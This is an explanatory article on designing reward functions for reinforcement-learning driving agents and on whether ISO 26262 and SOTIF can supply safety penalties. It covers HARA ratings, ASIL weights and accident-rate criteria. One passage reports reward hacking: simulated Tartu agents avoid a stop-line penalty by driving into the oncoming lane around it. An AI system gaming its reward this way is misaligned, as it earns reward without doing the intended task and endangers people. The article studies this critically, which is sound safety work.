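# Defining safety for reward functions in autonomous driving: ISO 26262, SOTIF and reinforcement learning

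## What a driving agent is trained on, and what the safety standards cover

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it does. In autonomous driving, the program is a driving agent that controls a vehicle, usually in a simulator. A formula called the reward function turns each moment of driving into a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to make the total as large as possible. The agent gets no instructions on how to drive, so the formula has to include everything its designers want from it, including safety. The car industry has two international standards for the safety of vehicle electronics and automated driving, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, but neither contains a number that a training algorithm could use to score safety.

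Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) had to pick such a number in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They train driving agents on a detailed map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they eventually want to run them on a real car. An agent earns 0.25 points for each waypoint it reaches along its route. If it hits another vehicle, it loses C × (1 + 0.1v) points, where v is its speed in metres per second and C is a coefficient between 0 and 1. With C at 1, an agent that crashes at 10 m/s (36 km/h) loses 2 points, as much as it earns from eight waypoints, or about forty seconds of driving at the speed limit. With C at 0.1, it loses 0.2 points, and the next waypoint more than makes up for the crash. The team drew C at random for each simulated vehicle so that traffic would include both careful and reckless drivers, and set it to 1 for testing. They took most of the scheme from Gigaflow,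 a system that Apple researchers published in 2025.

### States, actions, rewards and returns

The Tartu simulator advances in steps of a tenth of a second. The *state* is a full description of the situation at each step. The agent observes part of it: its own speed, the positions and speeds of the nearest 63 objects, the nearest 200 pieces of road, and the colour of the traffic lights. It then takes an *action*, which combines one of thirteen steering angles with one of seven accelerations. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action based on the state. In Tartu it is a neural network with roughly 600,000 adjustable values, which is small by current standards. After each action, the simulator computes the result and the reward function scores it. One run from start to finish is an *episode*, which in Tartu lasts 20, 30 or 40 seconds. A collision with a C of 0.5 or more ends the agent's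 run early.

The sum of the rewards over an episode is the *return*. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write it as

$$G(\tau) = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_{T-1}$$

Here τ is the whole drive, a sequence of T states with an action between each state and the next. Each r is the reward for one step, which the reward function computes from the state, the action and the next state. Traffic varies from one drive to another, so training maximises the average return that a policy π achieves, J(π) = E[G(τ)]. Roughly, the algorithm alternates between estimating how well the current policy does and changing the policy to do better. This takes far more driving than anyone could safely do on real roads, as Sisask and colleagues point out. One of their two models trained on 630 years of simulated driving in eight to ten days on a single graphics processor.

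Many designers also *discount* later rewards, multiplying each by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay:

$$G(\tau) = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-2} r_{T-1}$$

*Beyond Policy Support* (2026), which presents a method for learning to drive from recorded data, uses a discount factor of γ = 0.99 with steps of 0.1 seconds. At those settings, a collision ten seconds ahead counts 37% as much as an immediate one, and a collision thirty seconds ahead counts 5% as much. Discounting limits how far ahead a crash can matter, but it does not by itself make an agent reckless, because the future rewards for driving on shrink at the same rate.

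### The reward and the metric

Engineers judge the finished policy by a *performance metric*, which may differ from the reward formula they trained it on. Knox and colleagues advise making the two equivalent where possible, apart from any extra reward added only to help learning. Sisask and colleagues tested the Tartu agents, whose training reward differed from the metric, in CARLA, a driving simulator with its own standard routes and scoring. On one set of routes, their better model got a driving score of 23, while Gigaflow got 92. The two systems hit vehicles and pedestrians about equally often, and much of the difference in score came from red lights.

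The team manually reviewed 110 of the red-light violations. In about 84% of them, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed. The training reward penalised an agent for touching a red stop line, whereas CARLA penalises a car that is not fully inside the intersection when the light turns red, so these agents broke CARLA's rule while following the one they had learned. The other 16% are more worrying. The simulated stop line spanned only the lane entering the intersection, and the agents had learned to avoid the penalty by swinging into the oncoming lane and driving around the line. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the policy earns reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

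Stop signs are a third case. The team deliberately left out any penalty for driving over a stop line because the map did not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, which are much more common in Tartu. CARLA counts every failure to stop, whether or not it was dangerous. Of the 117 stop-sign violations the team watched, 62% happened when there was nobody the car needed to yield to, and 14% created a dangerous situation.

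### Where this training is in use

In 2025 and 2026, research teams have used reinforcement learning on cars in two main ways. The first is to train an agent from scratch in simulation, often by self-play, in which the other vehicles run the same policy and learn alongside it. Gigaflow works this way, and its developers reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road. Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues have since released an open-source version, described in *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, that matches Gigaflow's benchmark performance and trains on one graphics processor instead of eight. The second way is to start from real driving logs. Wang (2026), in *DriveZero*, turns the logs into interactive simulations, trains a "teacher" policy there by reinforcement learning, and then trains a camera-only planner to copy the teacher. The planner never copies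 a human driver's trajectory, so it depends heavily on the reward, with no human example to supply whatever the formula omits.

End-to-end models, which go from camera images to a planned path, more commonly begin with imitation. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as mainly useful for refining a policy that can already drive, towards aims such as safety margins that are hard to express in labelled examples. *AXE* (2026), an entry in a closed-loop driving challenge, uses imitation of real driving logs, then reinforcement learning in NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a similar approach inside a learned simulation of traffic. Baidu applies reinforcement learning to the simulated road users around the car because, according to *Apollo World* (2026), imitation only measures distance from what the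 recorded driver did and does not directly penalise a collision.

All of these teams had to decide what a collision costs.

| Work | What the reward trains | Cost of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Sisask and colleagues | Every moving vehicle in a simulated Tartu | C × (1 + 0.1v), with C between 0 and 1 |
| *AXE* | An end-to-end driving model | 1, and the episode ends |
| *Beyond Policy Support* | A policy learned from recorded data | The return for that 3.2-second stretch becomes −5 |
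| *Apollo World* | Simulated traffic around the car | A penalty with weight 10 |
| *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* | An end-to-end driving model | A yes-or-no penalty times a chosen weight |

A penalty is meaningful only relative to the other terms in the same formula, so the third column does not rank the designs by caution. In *AXE*, the collision penalty is no larger than the maximum reward for a single step, and the main deterrent is losing the reward from the rest of the episode. In *Apollo World*, the weight on a collision is about 67 times the weight on driving slower than the recorded vehicle did. According to *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), designers generally choose such values by expert intuition.

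### The two standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published ISO 26262, the older standard, in 2011. The edition in force is ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), and a twelve-week ballot on a draft of the next one, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2026), opened on 14 October 2026. ISO 26262 covers *functional safety*, which ISO (2022) restates as the "absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour" of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. A typical concern is a braking controller that fails because of a broken chip or a software bug. Engineers list the hazards that a malfunction could cause, rate them in a procedure called HARA, and set safety goals. The ratings determine how rigorous the engineering has to be. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) counts 83 software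 methods among the standard's requirements.

ISO 21448 deals with vehicles that are dangerous even though nothing in them has broken. The same ISO subcommittee prepared it, and ISO published it in June 2022 as *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), replacing a preliminary version from 2019. ISO now lists it as due for revision. ISO defines safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the "absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards resulting from functional insufficiencies". An insufficiency can lie in the specification, when the developers left something out or got it wrong, or in performance, such as when a camera cannot see far enough in rain. ISO names machine learning as an area where such problems arise. As a rough guide, *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) suggests thinking of SOTIF as covering the safety of the automated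 driver, and ISO 26262 as covering the more traditional electronics.

The Tartu agents that drove around the red stop line fall under SOTIF because their software ran exactly as written. ISO covers functional insufficiencies in ISO 21448 because they need different remedies, and notes that ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe. It acknowledges that these insufficiencies could also be considered systematic faults, and on that reading a bad reward function would fall under ISO 26262.

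Both definitions rest on "unreasonable risk". *Risk* is the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. Reinforcement learning combines the two in a similar way, because maximising an average return weights each penalty by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1 point and a one-in-a-hundred-thousand chance of losing 100 points both lower the average return by 0.001, so training treats them as equal. ISO's definition doesn't require probability and severity to be multiplied, so it leaves open whether a frequent scrape and a rare death can count as equal risks. "Unreasonable" is even harder to put into numbers, because a risk is unreasonable if people judge it "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". A simulator can't compute that, so somebody has to make the judgement beforehand and express it as a penalty or a limit.

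### A gap, or a category mistake?

In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) reviewed published driving rewards and sorted the reward terms into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. They also checked whether industry standards could supply definitions for these categories. They found that ISO 26262 and SOTIF address other aspects of safety, and that neither offers a definition that "can be applied to the development of reward or objective functions". They consider a standard with such a definition essential if rewards are to keep driving agents safe.

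The review offers little argument for this and does not go through the clauses of either standard. It cites the vocabulary part of ISO 26262 and the 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448, whose definitions ISO reworked for the 2022 edition. The newer definitions, given above, do not contain a penalty either, so the review seems to be right on this narrow factual point.

The same group then proposed its own safety reward in *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025). Its collision penalty rises from 0.5 at standstill to 1 at the car's top speed, and is then multiplied by a weight tuned by experiment. The full reward also includes a term for risky closeness to other vehicles. At simulated intersections without traffic lights, it cut collision rates by 21% on average compared with baseline rewards. This is a useful improvement, but an engineer cannot determine from a comparison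 with other rewards whether the remaining collisions amount to an unreasonable risk.

An obvious reply to the 2024 review is that ISO never set out to provide a training objective. ISO presents ISO 26262 as a framework to assist development, with requirements on both the product and the process by which a company builds it. The draft of the next edition's part on supporting processes explicitly excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems from its scope. ISO describes ISO 21448 as a "general argument framework and guidance on measures". On this view, a reward function is one more thing that engineers design however they like, before using the standards to argue that the resulting car is safe enough, so complaining that the standards don't contain one would misunderstand their purpose.

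The reply works better for ISO 26262 than for ISO 21448. One of ISO's examples of an insufficient specification is an adaptive cruise control that fails to keep a safe distance because its developers specified the following distance incompletely. For an agent trained by reinforcement learning, the reward function is a large part of the specification, and a reward that omits following distance looks like the same defect. If it is, ISO 21448 clearly covers bad reward functions, though it doesn't provide a good one. Both standards also require engineers to make judgements similar to those a reward designer needs. ISO 26262 requires severity ratings in the HARA, and ISO 21448 requires an acceptance criterion, which can be as concrete as a maximum number of incidents per hour. The missing definition matters less if someone can derive a penalty from these judgements.

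## Trying to turn ISO 26262 into a reward

Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) grades dangerous events, so it is a natural place to look for a penalty. If those grades worked as penalty weights, a designer could take the safety part of a reward function almost directly from the standard.

### From a malfunction to a safety goal

With support from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the Volpe National Transportation Systems Center carried out an example HARA of a generic lane-centring system, which continuously steers a car to keep it in its lane. The Volpe engineers defined 48 *operating situations* using four variables: speed, road type, whether the driver is manoeuvring, and whether pedestrians are present. They also used seven guide words, such as "loss of function", "more than intended" and "incorrect direction", to work out how each of the system's 24 functions could go wrong.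 This produced 153 *malfunctions*, 113 of which could lead to a hazard. They combined these with the results of a second method to identify five hazards for the whole vehicle, including too little steering, too much steering and an unexpected shutdown.

A hazard in a particular operating situation is a *hazardous event*. Engineers rate each one on three scales.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
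|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Fatal injuries, or survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
| 4 | – | High probability | – |

Severity covers only injuries to people, so a crash that wrecks the car but hurts nobody is S0. One method in the standard uses the Abbreviated Injury Scale, a medical scale from 0 to 6. An event is S3 if it carries more than a 10% chance of an injury graded 5 or 6, and S2 if it isn't S3 but carries more than a 10% chance of an injury graded 3 or above. Exposure describes the driving situation, not the malfunction. The Volpe engineers rated fast driving on a divided highway E4 because it takes up more than a tenth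 of driving time, however rarely the steering fails. Controllability is the ability of the people involved to avoid the harm by reacting in time.

Engineers then look up the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) in a table. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, reproduces the whole table by adding the three class numbers. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, the most demanding level, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Events with a lower sum, or a zero on any scale, are labelled QM (quality management), which means ordinary engineering practice is enough.

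In one event from the Volpe analysis, a car is travelling at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway and the driver has stopped paying attention. The lane-centring system steers too little, so the car leaves the road and hits a solid obstacle. The crash could easily kill someone (S3), the situation is common (E4), and an inattentive driver can do little to prevent the crash (C3). The ratings add up to 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so the event is ASIL D.

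*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another event, from a collection of industrial HARAs. A car slowing from about 40 km/h at an urban junction produces unrequested drive force while a pedestrian or cyclist is crossing 33 metres ahead. The experts again chose S3 and E4, but they rated controllability C1, apparently because the driver still has room to react. The sum is 8, so this event is ASIL B.

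The last step is to write a *safety goal* for each hazard, such as preventing excessive steering that takes the car out of its lane. The goal gets the highest ASIL that the hazard received in any situation, and the requirements that engineers derive from the goal inherit that level.

### How consistent the ratings are

Looking up the ASIL is mechanical, but the three ratings it depends on are judgements. SAFARI is a benchmark of 3,000 HARA cases from industry, all about unintended drive force. Two functional-safety engineers independently reviewed each case and agreed about 90% of the time, and a senior colleague settled the rest. The 90% probably overstates how consistent the ratings are, because the reviewers were looking at finished workshop results that other engineers had already checked, and because the figure also covers written items such as the safety goal. Two teams rating the same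 vehicle from scratch might well agree less often.

Wu and colleagues also tested nine language models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They scored the answers by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights rare and common classes equally. The best scores were 0.514 for severity, 0.318 for exposure, 0.216 for controllability and 0.261 for the resulting ASIL. A short list of fixed rules scored 0.171 on the ASIL, higher than five of the eighteen combinations of model and prompt.

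The mistakes often understated the risk. The models put 14.9% of the cases that deserved an ASIL into QM, and 41.0% when the prompt asked them to write out their reasoning first. At the urban junction, a model made the opposite error, rating controllability C3 instead of C1, which raised the event from ASIL B to ASIL D. If the ASIL were used as a penalty weight, one such disagreement would move the penalty by two levels. GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, so current systems may do better.

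### The ASIL as a penalty weight

Suppose a designer goes ahead anyway. The simplest conversion gives QM a weight of 0 and ASILs A to D the weights 1 to 4. The reward for step t is then

$$r_t = \text{progress}_t - \sum_i w_i\, x_{i,t}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of hazardous event i, and $x_{i,t}$ is 1 if that event causes harm at step t and 0 otherwise. Under this reward, leaving the highway and hitting an obstacle costs 4 points, while running over the pedestrian at the junction costs 2. The experts gave both crashes the same severity, so something has gone wrong.

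HARA poses a problem even before the weights, because it only lists events that begin with a malfunction, so it would probably miss the Tartu agents that drove around the red stop line. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) takes a broader view, in which engineers can trace a badly built or gamed reward function to a fault and handle it under the existing guidelines. ISO has since placed the functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms under ISO 21448.

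This is probably the easiest problem to get around. A pedestrian's injuries are the same whatever caused the crash, so a designer could apply ISO 26262's ratings to events that involve no fault. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2023) note in *Risk Management Core* that ISO 21448 mostly refers back to ISO 26262 for evaluating risk.

The weights are harder to justify. ISO 26262 ranks ASIL D above ASIL B but does not specify by how much, so weights of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 would preserve the order as well as weights of 1 to 4. Suppose one policy causes a single ASIL D crash over some distance and another causes three ASIL B crashes over the same distance. With weights of 1 to 4, the first policy loses 4 points and the second loses 6, so training favours the first. With powers of ten, the first loses 1,000 points and the second loses 30, so training favours the second.

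There is a decent argument for the powers of ten, because adding class numbers makes sense if each class represents a tenfold step (adding logarithms is the same as multiplying). Some of the failure rates in the standard fit this reading. Schildbach lists the maximum incident rates for a component that a company wants to reuse based on its field record: 1 per billion hours for ASIL D, 10 for C, 100 for B and 1,000 for A. However, the targets for random hardware failures are 10 per billion hours for D and 100 for both C and B, so B and C do not differ there. These rates also limit how often a part may fail, not how bad a crash is. Salem and colleagues found that ISO 26262 gives neither the acceptable risk behind each ASIL nor the amount of risk reduction each one requires. A designer therefore cannot work out the ratio from the standard.

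Controllability raises a different problem because it depends on what people can still do after the failure. Schildbach defines it by an average driver in suitable condition with standard training. The Volpe engineers found no clear guidance on rating it for automated vehicles. They chose C3 for automation Levels 4 and 5, where the car may have no steering wheel or pedals. At Level 1, where the system only assists a human driver, four of the five lane-centring hazards were ASIL B and one was ASIL D. From Level 3 upwards, all five were ASIL D. If those ratings were used as penalty weights, a driverless agent would receive the same penalty for all five hazards.

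*Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (Abbaspour, Arab and Mousavi, 2024) defines controllability as the ability of "the driver or system" to prevent or mitigate the hazard. This definition may help in analysing a design, but it doesn't work in a reward, because training changes the system's ability to avoid a crash. The penalty for a crash would therefore fall as the policy got better at avoiding it.

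Even a perfectly rated ASIL sets only the "necessary rigour of analysis, design and verification activities" (*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, 2026). It does not measure the amount of harm. NHTSA points out that a hazard rated S3 can end up at ASIL A or even QM without being any less severe. Severity also cannot be inferred from the ASIL, since an ASIL B can come from S1, S2 or S3.

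Under *ASIL decomposition*, ISO 26262 allows engineers to develop two components to lower ASILs if the components are sufficiently independent and each can meet the safety requirement alone. Adding a second braking system might lower the ASIL for both systems, but it wouldn't make a pedestrian's injuries any less severe if the car hit them at 40 km/h.

### Counting frequency twice

A designer could discard the ASIL and assign a proper number to each class instead, but exposure would still cause a problem. The argument for this is original analysis based on the definitions of exposure and return, not a published result.

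Let $e_i$ be the share of driving time that the car spends in situation i. Let $p_i(\pi)$ be the number of crashes per hour in that situation under policy π, and $s_i$ the harm from one crash. If the penalty for a crash equals its harm, the average loss per hour of driving is

$$L(\pi) = \sum_i e_i\, p_i(\pi)\, s_i$$

Exposure is already in this sum, although the designer never put it in the penalty. An agent that spends a tenth of its time in some situation meets that situation's crashes only during that tenth. If the designer also multiplies the penalty by exposure, the loss becomes

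$$L'(\pi) = \sum_i e_i^2\, p_i(\pi)\, s_i$$

Suppose a common situation fills 10% of driving time and a rare one fills 0.1%. In both, the car crashes once per 1,000 hours spent in the situation, and a crash does 100 points of harm. The common situation then contributes 0.01 points of loss per hour of driving and the rare one 0.0001, which is the correct ratio of 100 to 1. Multiplying the penalties by exposure changes them to 10 points and 0.1 points, which raises the ratio of losses to 10,000 to 1.

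The ratio understates the effect on driving. Once the car is in the rare situation, its rarity should no longer matter, yet the agent loses only 0.1 points for a crash that does 100 points of harm. Reaching a waypoint in the Tartu simulator earns 0.25 points, so unless the crash also ends the drive, the agent gains more than it loses by hitting someone to reach the next waypoint.

ASIL weights have a milder form of the same flaw. An event rated S3 and C3 is ASIL D at E4 but ASIL A at E1, so the penalty for an equally deadly crash is 4 points in a common situation and 1 point in a very rare one. Controllability is also counted twice if the people in the simulator react to danger. When a simulated pedestrian jumps clear, the agent avoids the crash penalty. Reducing that penalty because pedestrians can often jump clear counts their ability to escape a second time. The penalty for the junction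 crash was too small because its C1 rating reflects a good chance of avoiding the collision, while the penalty applies only if the collision happens.

Exposure does have a legitimate use in training. A designer may want dangerous situations to be more common in the simulator than on real roads, and the average return then reflects the simulator's mix. If situation i makes up a share $q_i$ of training and $e_i$ of real driving, multiplying its rewards by $e_i/q_i$ restores the real proportions. This needs measured frequencies, because the classes E0 to E4 are too coarse. The factor also has to apply to every reward in that situation, including the reward for progress. If it shrinks only the penalty, the penalty for crashing is again too small relative to the reward for progress.

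Even measured frequencies are only a starting point, because they depend on the policy. Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) raise this in *The Quantitative Risk Norm* as an objection to using HARA for automated vehicles at all. For a car with a human driver, engineers can take exposure from statistics on typical use. An automated system's earlier decisions affect which situations it meets later. For example, if its developers treat braking harder than 3 m/s² as uncomfortable, it should rarely need to brake much harder than 4 m/s². The average return reflects this without any exposure rating, since a policy that stays out of a dangerous situation has fewer crashes there.

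### Published attempts

Searches of preprints and the wider web found no published reward function derived from a HARA. The closest work starts from hazard analysis but does not derive a reward function from it. *From Hazard Analysis to Hazard Mitigation Planning* (2018) builds a graph of dangerous states and the actions that could mitigate them, each with a probability and a cost, so that a planner can search for the lowest-risk path. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) recommends extra rewards where an agent receives too little feedback, but does not derive their size from the hazards. *RL-STPA* (2026) applies hazard analysis to a trained agent and uses the results to retrain it.

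Reward designers grade collisions by severity without using HARA. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) deducts 10 points for hitting another vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Abouelazm and colleagues drew their reward term for risky closeness from two safety models, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and Nvidia's Safety Force Field.

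### What a designer can still use

The severity scale is worth keeping because it leaves out both frequency and controllability. It ranks injuries, based on a medical scale, and keeps them separate from damage to the car. But it does not define how many S1 crashes are as bad as one S3 crash, and it puts a single death and a dozen deaths in the same class, S3.

Getting the severity class from a simulator also takes some care. Wu and colleagues tried a simple rule that assigned S3 to any case involving a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For other road users it used the difference in speed: S3 from 30 km/h, S2 from 15 km/h and S1 below that. The rule scored a macro-F1 of 0.444 against the experts' ratings. It beat twelve of the eighteen combinations of language model and prompt, but six of the nine models did better than the rule when shown a few worked examples and not asked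 to write out their reasoning. Speed and type of road user seem to leave out a good deal of what the experts considered.

Safety goals work better as limits than as penalties. Preventing the car from steering out of its lane is already a condition for the policy to meet, although training needs a number to go with it. Warg and colleagues propose a way to get one. In place of the usual HARA, they set a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, such as severe injury or death, and engineers divide that budget among types of incident. The limits hold if, for every consequence class j,

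$$\sum_k f_{j,k} < f_j^{\max}$$

where $f_{j,k}$ is how often incidents of type k lead to consequences of class j. In an invented example, 70% of collisions with vulnerable road users at under 10 km/h cause light injuries and 30% cause moderate ones, so making these collisions rarer frees up part of both budgets. Each type of incident then gets its own safety goal, which is to keep it below a stated frequency. A simulator can count such incidents, so a training algorithm could treat the frequency as a constraint.

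Warg and colleagues leave the limits open, because nobody has settled how safe an automated vehicle needs to be. They also warn that staying within a total limit on deaths is not enough. If children are harder to avoid than adults, engineers could meet that limit with a vehicle that kills only children, which hardly anyone would accept.

The standard's requirements for the hardware and software around the policy carry over most directly. The policy runs on a computer, and for an ASIL D goal the target for dangerous random hardware failures is 10 per billion hours. Engineers also have to stop other programs on that computer from overwriting the policy's memory or delaying its calculations. The standard fits the neural network itself less well. According to *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), functional safety standards have traditionally failed to address what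 is distinctive about software that learns.

A designer can also put the malfunctions from a HARA into the simulator and train the policy with weak brakes or a failed sensor. Warg and colleagues argue that an automated system can cope with brakes limited to 4 m/s² on dry asphalt, as long as it has information about the limit and adjusts its driving. The penalty for a crash should then be the same as with working brakes.

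## Trying to turn SOTIF into a reward

ISO 21448 seems the more promising standard to convert into a reward, because it covers danger that arises without a malfunction, which is the usual problem with a trained policy. It also defines several terms that look much like objectives, including one that can be expressed as a maximum accident rate.

### From a triggering condition to harm

ISO describes harm as the result of a chain of causes. The chain starts with a *functional insufficiency*, which is a gap in the vehicle's specification or a limit on its performance. This may do no damage for years, until a *triggering condition* in the driving scenario activates it and causes *hazardous behaviour*. If the behaviour occurs where it can hurt someone, the result is a *hazardous event*, and if nobody controls the event in time, it ends in *harm*.

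Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, give an invented example that suits a learned driving system. An automated car is passing a row of parked vehicles on a city street, and a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The insufficiency is that the developers never specified that parts of the street can be hidden from view and contain people, so the car cannot correctly predict what a hidden pedestrian will do. The triggering condition is the pedestrian in the hidden area. The hazardous behaviour is following the lane too fast to stop in time, and the harm is the pedestrian's injury.

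Nolte and colleagues call the collision the hazardous event. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, place the event earlier. In their example, a car's failure to brake as it approaches a stopped vehicle is already a hazardous event, because the driver in front might still prevent the crash by pulling away. For a reward designer, the choice of definition changes when the agent loses points. If the penalty applies to the collision, passing the parked cars too fast goes unpenalized on the many drives when nobody steps out. If it applies to the earlier event, the agent also loses points when the pedestrian sees the car and jumps back.

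Moving the penalty even earlier, to each error the system makes, works less well. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that a single error is usually harmless. If an object detector misses an obstacle in one camera frame, the car can compensate by braking slightly harder afterwards. The danger comes from a pattern of errors, such as missing the obstacle for too much of the approach. A reward computed from one state, one action and the next state penalizes the first missed frame and the twentieth equally, unless the designer adds a running count to the state. A collision penalty avoids this problem because only lapses that last too long lead to a collision.

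Looking for errors in a planner, the part of the system that decides where to drive, is also circular. An object detector is wrong if it disagrees with what is on the road. Czarnecki and Kuwajima note that planning has no such ground truth, so engineers have to judge a planned action by its quality or by how far it departs from a desired policy. They therefore need to know how they want the car to drive before they can find the planner's errors, but the designer hoped to learn that from the standard.

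### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 classifies driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) gives the numbering of these categories.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The street with parked cars starts in area 3 if nobody has thought about hidden pedestrians. The scenario moves to area 2 once engineers identify the problem, and to area 1 once the car reliably slows down on such streets. SOTIF work aims to reduce the risk in areas 2 and 3.

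In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's summary of the process, engineers specify the system, identify hazards, rate them for severity, exposure and controllability, and set acceptance criteria. They then look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions, test the known hazardous scenarios and explore for unknown ones. Whenever the estimated risk does not meet the criteria, they modify the system and repeat the process. A hazard in the lowest class for severity or controllability (S0 or C0) needs no analysis of its causes, because its risk counts as reasonable. This includes crashes that only dent the cars, so a designer who wants the agent to avoid dents has to add that aim separately.

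### Definitions that resemble an objective

Five terms in ISO's vocabulary come close to saying what a driving system should achieve.

| Term | ISO's definition or example | Nearest equivalent in training |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance criterion | One accident per X km | A limit on the policy's accident rate |
| Validation target | No hazardous behaviour in a Y-hour endurance run | A test of the trained policy |
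| Driving policy | "strategy and rules defining acceptable actions" | A set of permitted actions for each state |
| Goals and values | "staying between the lane markings" | Reward terms and their relative importance |
| Vehicle-level SOTIF strategy | A set of requirements for the whole vehicle | Conditions for the finished policy to meet |

The driving policy has the most convenient form for a reward, because it applies to individual actions. It is not a policy in the reinforcement learning sense. A trained policy picks one action, while ISO's driving policy defines which actions would be acceptable. If A(s) is the set of acceptable actions in state s, a designer could write

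$$r_t = \text{progress}_t - w \cdot \mathbf{1}[a_t \notin A(s_t)]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the agent's action is outside the set and 0 otherwise. The definition does not say which actions belong in the set, though. Somebody still has to decide how fast a car may pass a parked van, and how large w should be.

ISO attaches goals and values to a scenario, and one example of a value is to "prioritize safety of pedestrians over avoiding monetary damage". A designer could express this with weights, such as a penalty of 1,000 points for hitting a pedestrian and 1 point for damaging a parked car. The agent would then accept a one-in-2,000 chance of hitting the pedestrian to avoid certain damage to the car, since the average penalty is 0.5 points instead of 1. If "prioritize" means that no amount of damage can outweigh a pedestrian's safety, no finite weight is large enough. But an agent that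 followed this rule would damage any number of cars to remove a tiny risk to a pedestrian, which is probably not what ISO meant either.

ISO allows an acceptance criterion to be a physical limit that defines when behaviour becomes hazardous, rather than a rate. For example, it suggests comparing an unwanted steering movement by a lane-keeping system with a gust of side wind. A simulator can check a limit on sideways movement at every step, so this kind of criterion is easy to turn into a reward. However, the comparison works because drivers have shown that they can control a car in a gust, and a driverless car has nobody to correct the steering.

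### From a rate to a reward

For a whole driving agent, the accident rate is the natural criterion to try. If N is the number of accidents and L the distance in kilometres that policy π drives in traffic D, one accident per X km means

$$\lambda(\pi, D) = \frac{E[N]}{E[L]} \le \frac{1}{X}$$

A reward has to score each step, but the rate λ describes a policy over a great deal of driving. No single step meets or breaks the limit, and even a crash does not prove that the policy has failed, because the criterion allows some crashes.

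The most obvious reward deducts c points per accident, so that training maximises progress minus c times the expected number of accidents. This reward does not include X. Suppose X is 1 million km, and a fast policy has 2 accidents over that distance while a cautious one has 0.5. The fast policy also earns 100 more points for progress. If c is 50, it loses 75 points for its 1.5 extra accidents and still scores higher, even though it fails the criterion. If c is 100, it loses 150 points and the cautious policy scores higher. Choosing c to meet a given X therefore requires knowing how many points the agent earns for progress and which policies it could learn.

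The rate also depends on driving conditions. Suppose a policy has 0.1 accidents per million km in clear weather and 10 in fog. If 1% of its driving is in fog, the overall rate is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 10, or about 0.2 per million km. If 10% is in fog, the rate is about 1.1. With X at 1 million km, the policy passes with 1% fog and fails with 10%. ISO similarly acknowledges that validation targets depend on the target markets and operational scenarios. A step reward contains no information about how common fog is, so the mix of conditions has to come from the simulator.

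The developer must also choose X. ISO's example derives it from traffic statistics, and the standard's bibliography lists accident databases for Britain, Germany, the United States and Europe as a whole. These would presumably give different values, depending in part on what counts as an accident, since a figure that includes every minor collision is much higher than one limited to deaths.

The statistics also can't establish what is unreasonable, which ISO defines by reference to societal moral concepts. Nolte and colleagues assume for their example that people want a lower net risk than human drivers pose in comparable conditions. This is a sensible starting point, but a net figure can hide who bears the risk and where. The vehicle that Warg and colleagues imagined, which kills only children, could meet this criterion, and so could one that is much safer than human drivers on motorways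 but somewhat more dangerous near schools.

Unknown scenarios are a different kind of obstacle. A collision penalty does cover crashes that nobody foresaw, as long as they occur in the simulator. If scenario i makes up a share $q_i$ of training and the policy's average return in it is $J_i(\pi)$, training maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_i q_i\, J_i(\pi)$$

A scenario that the simulator never produces has $q_i = 0$, so even a large penalty for crashing there has no effect on what the agent learns. According to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), *ISO/PAS 21448*, the preliminary version of the standard, explicitly accounts for unknown situations that the training data do not cover and offers a way to reduce them. Self-play helps to some extent because it produces situations that no engineer wrote down.

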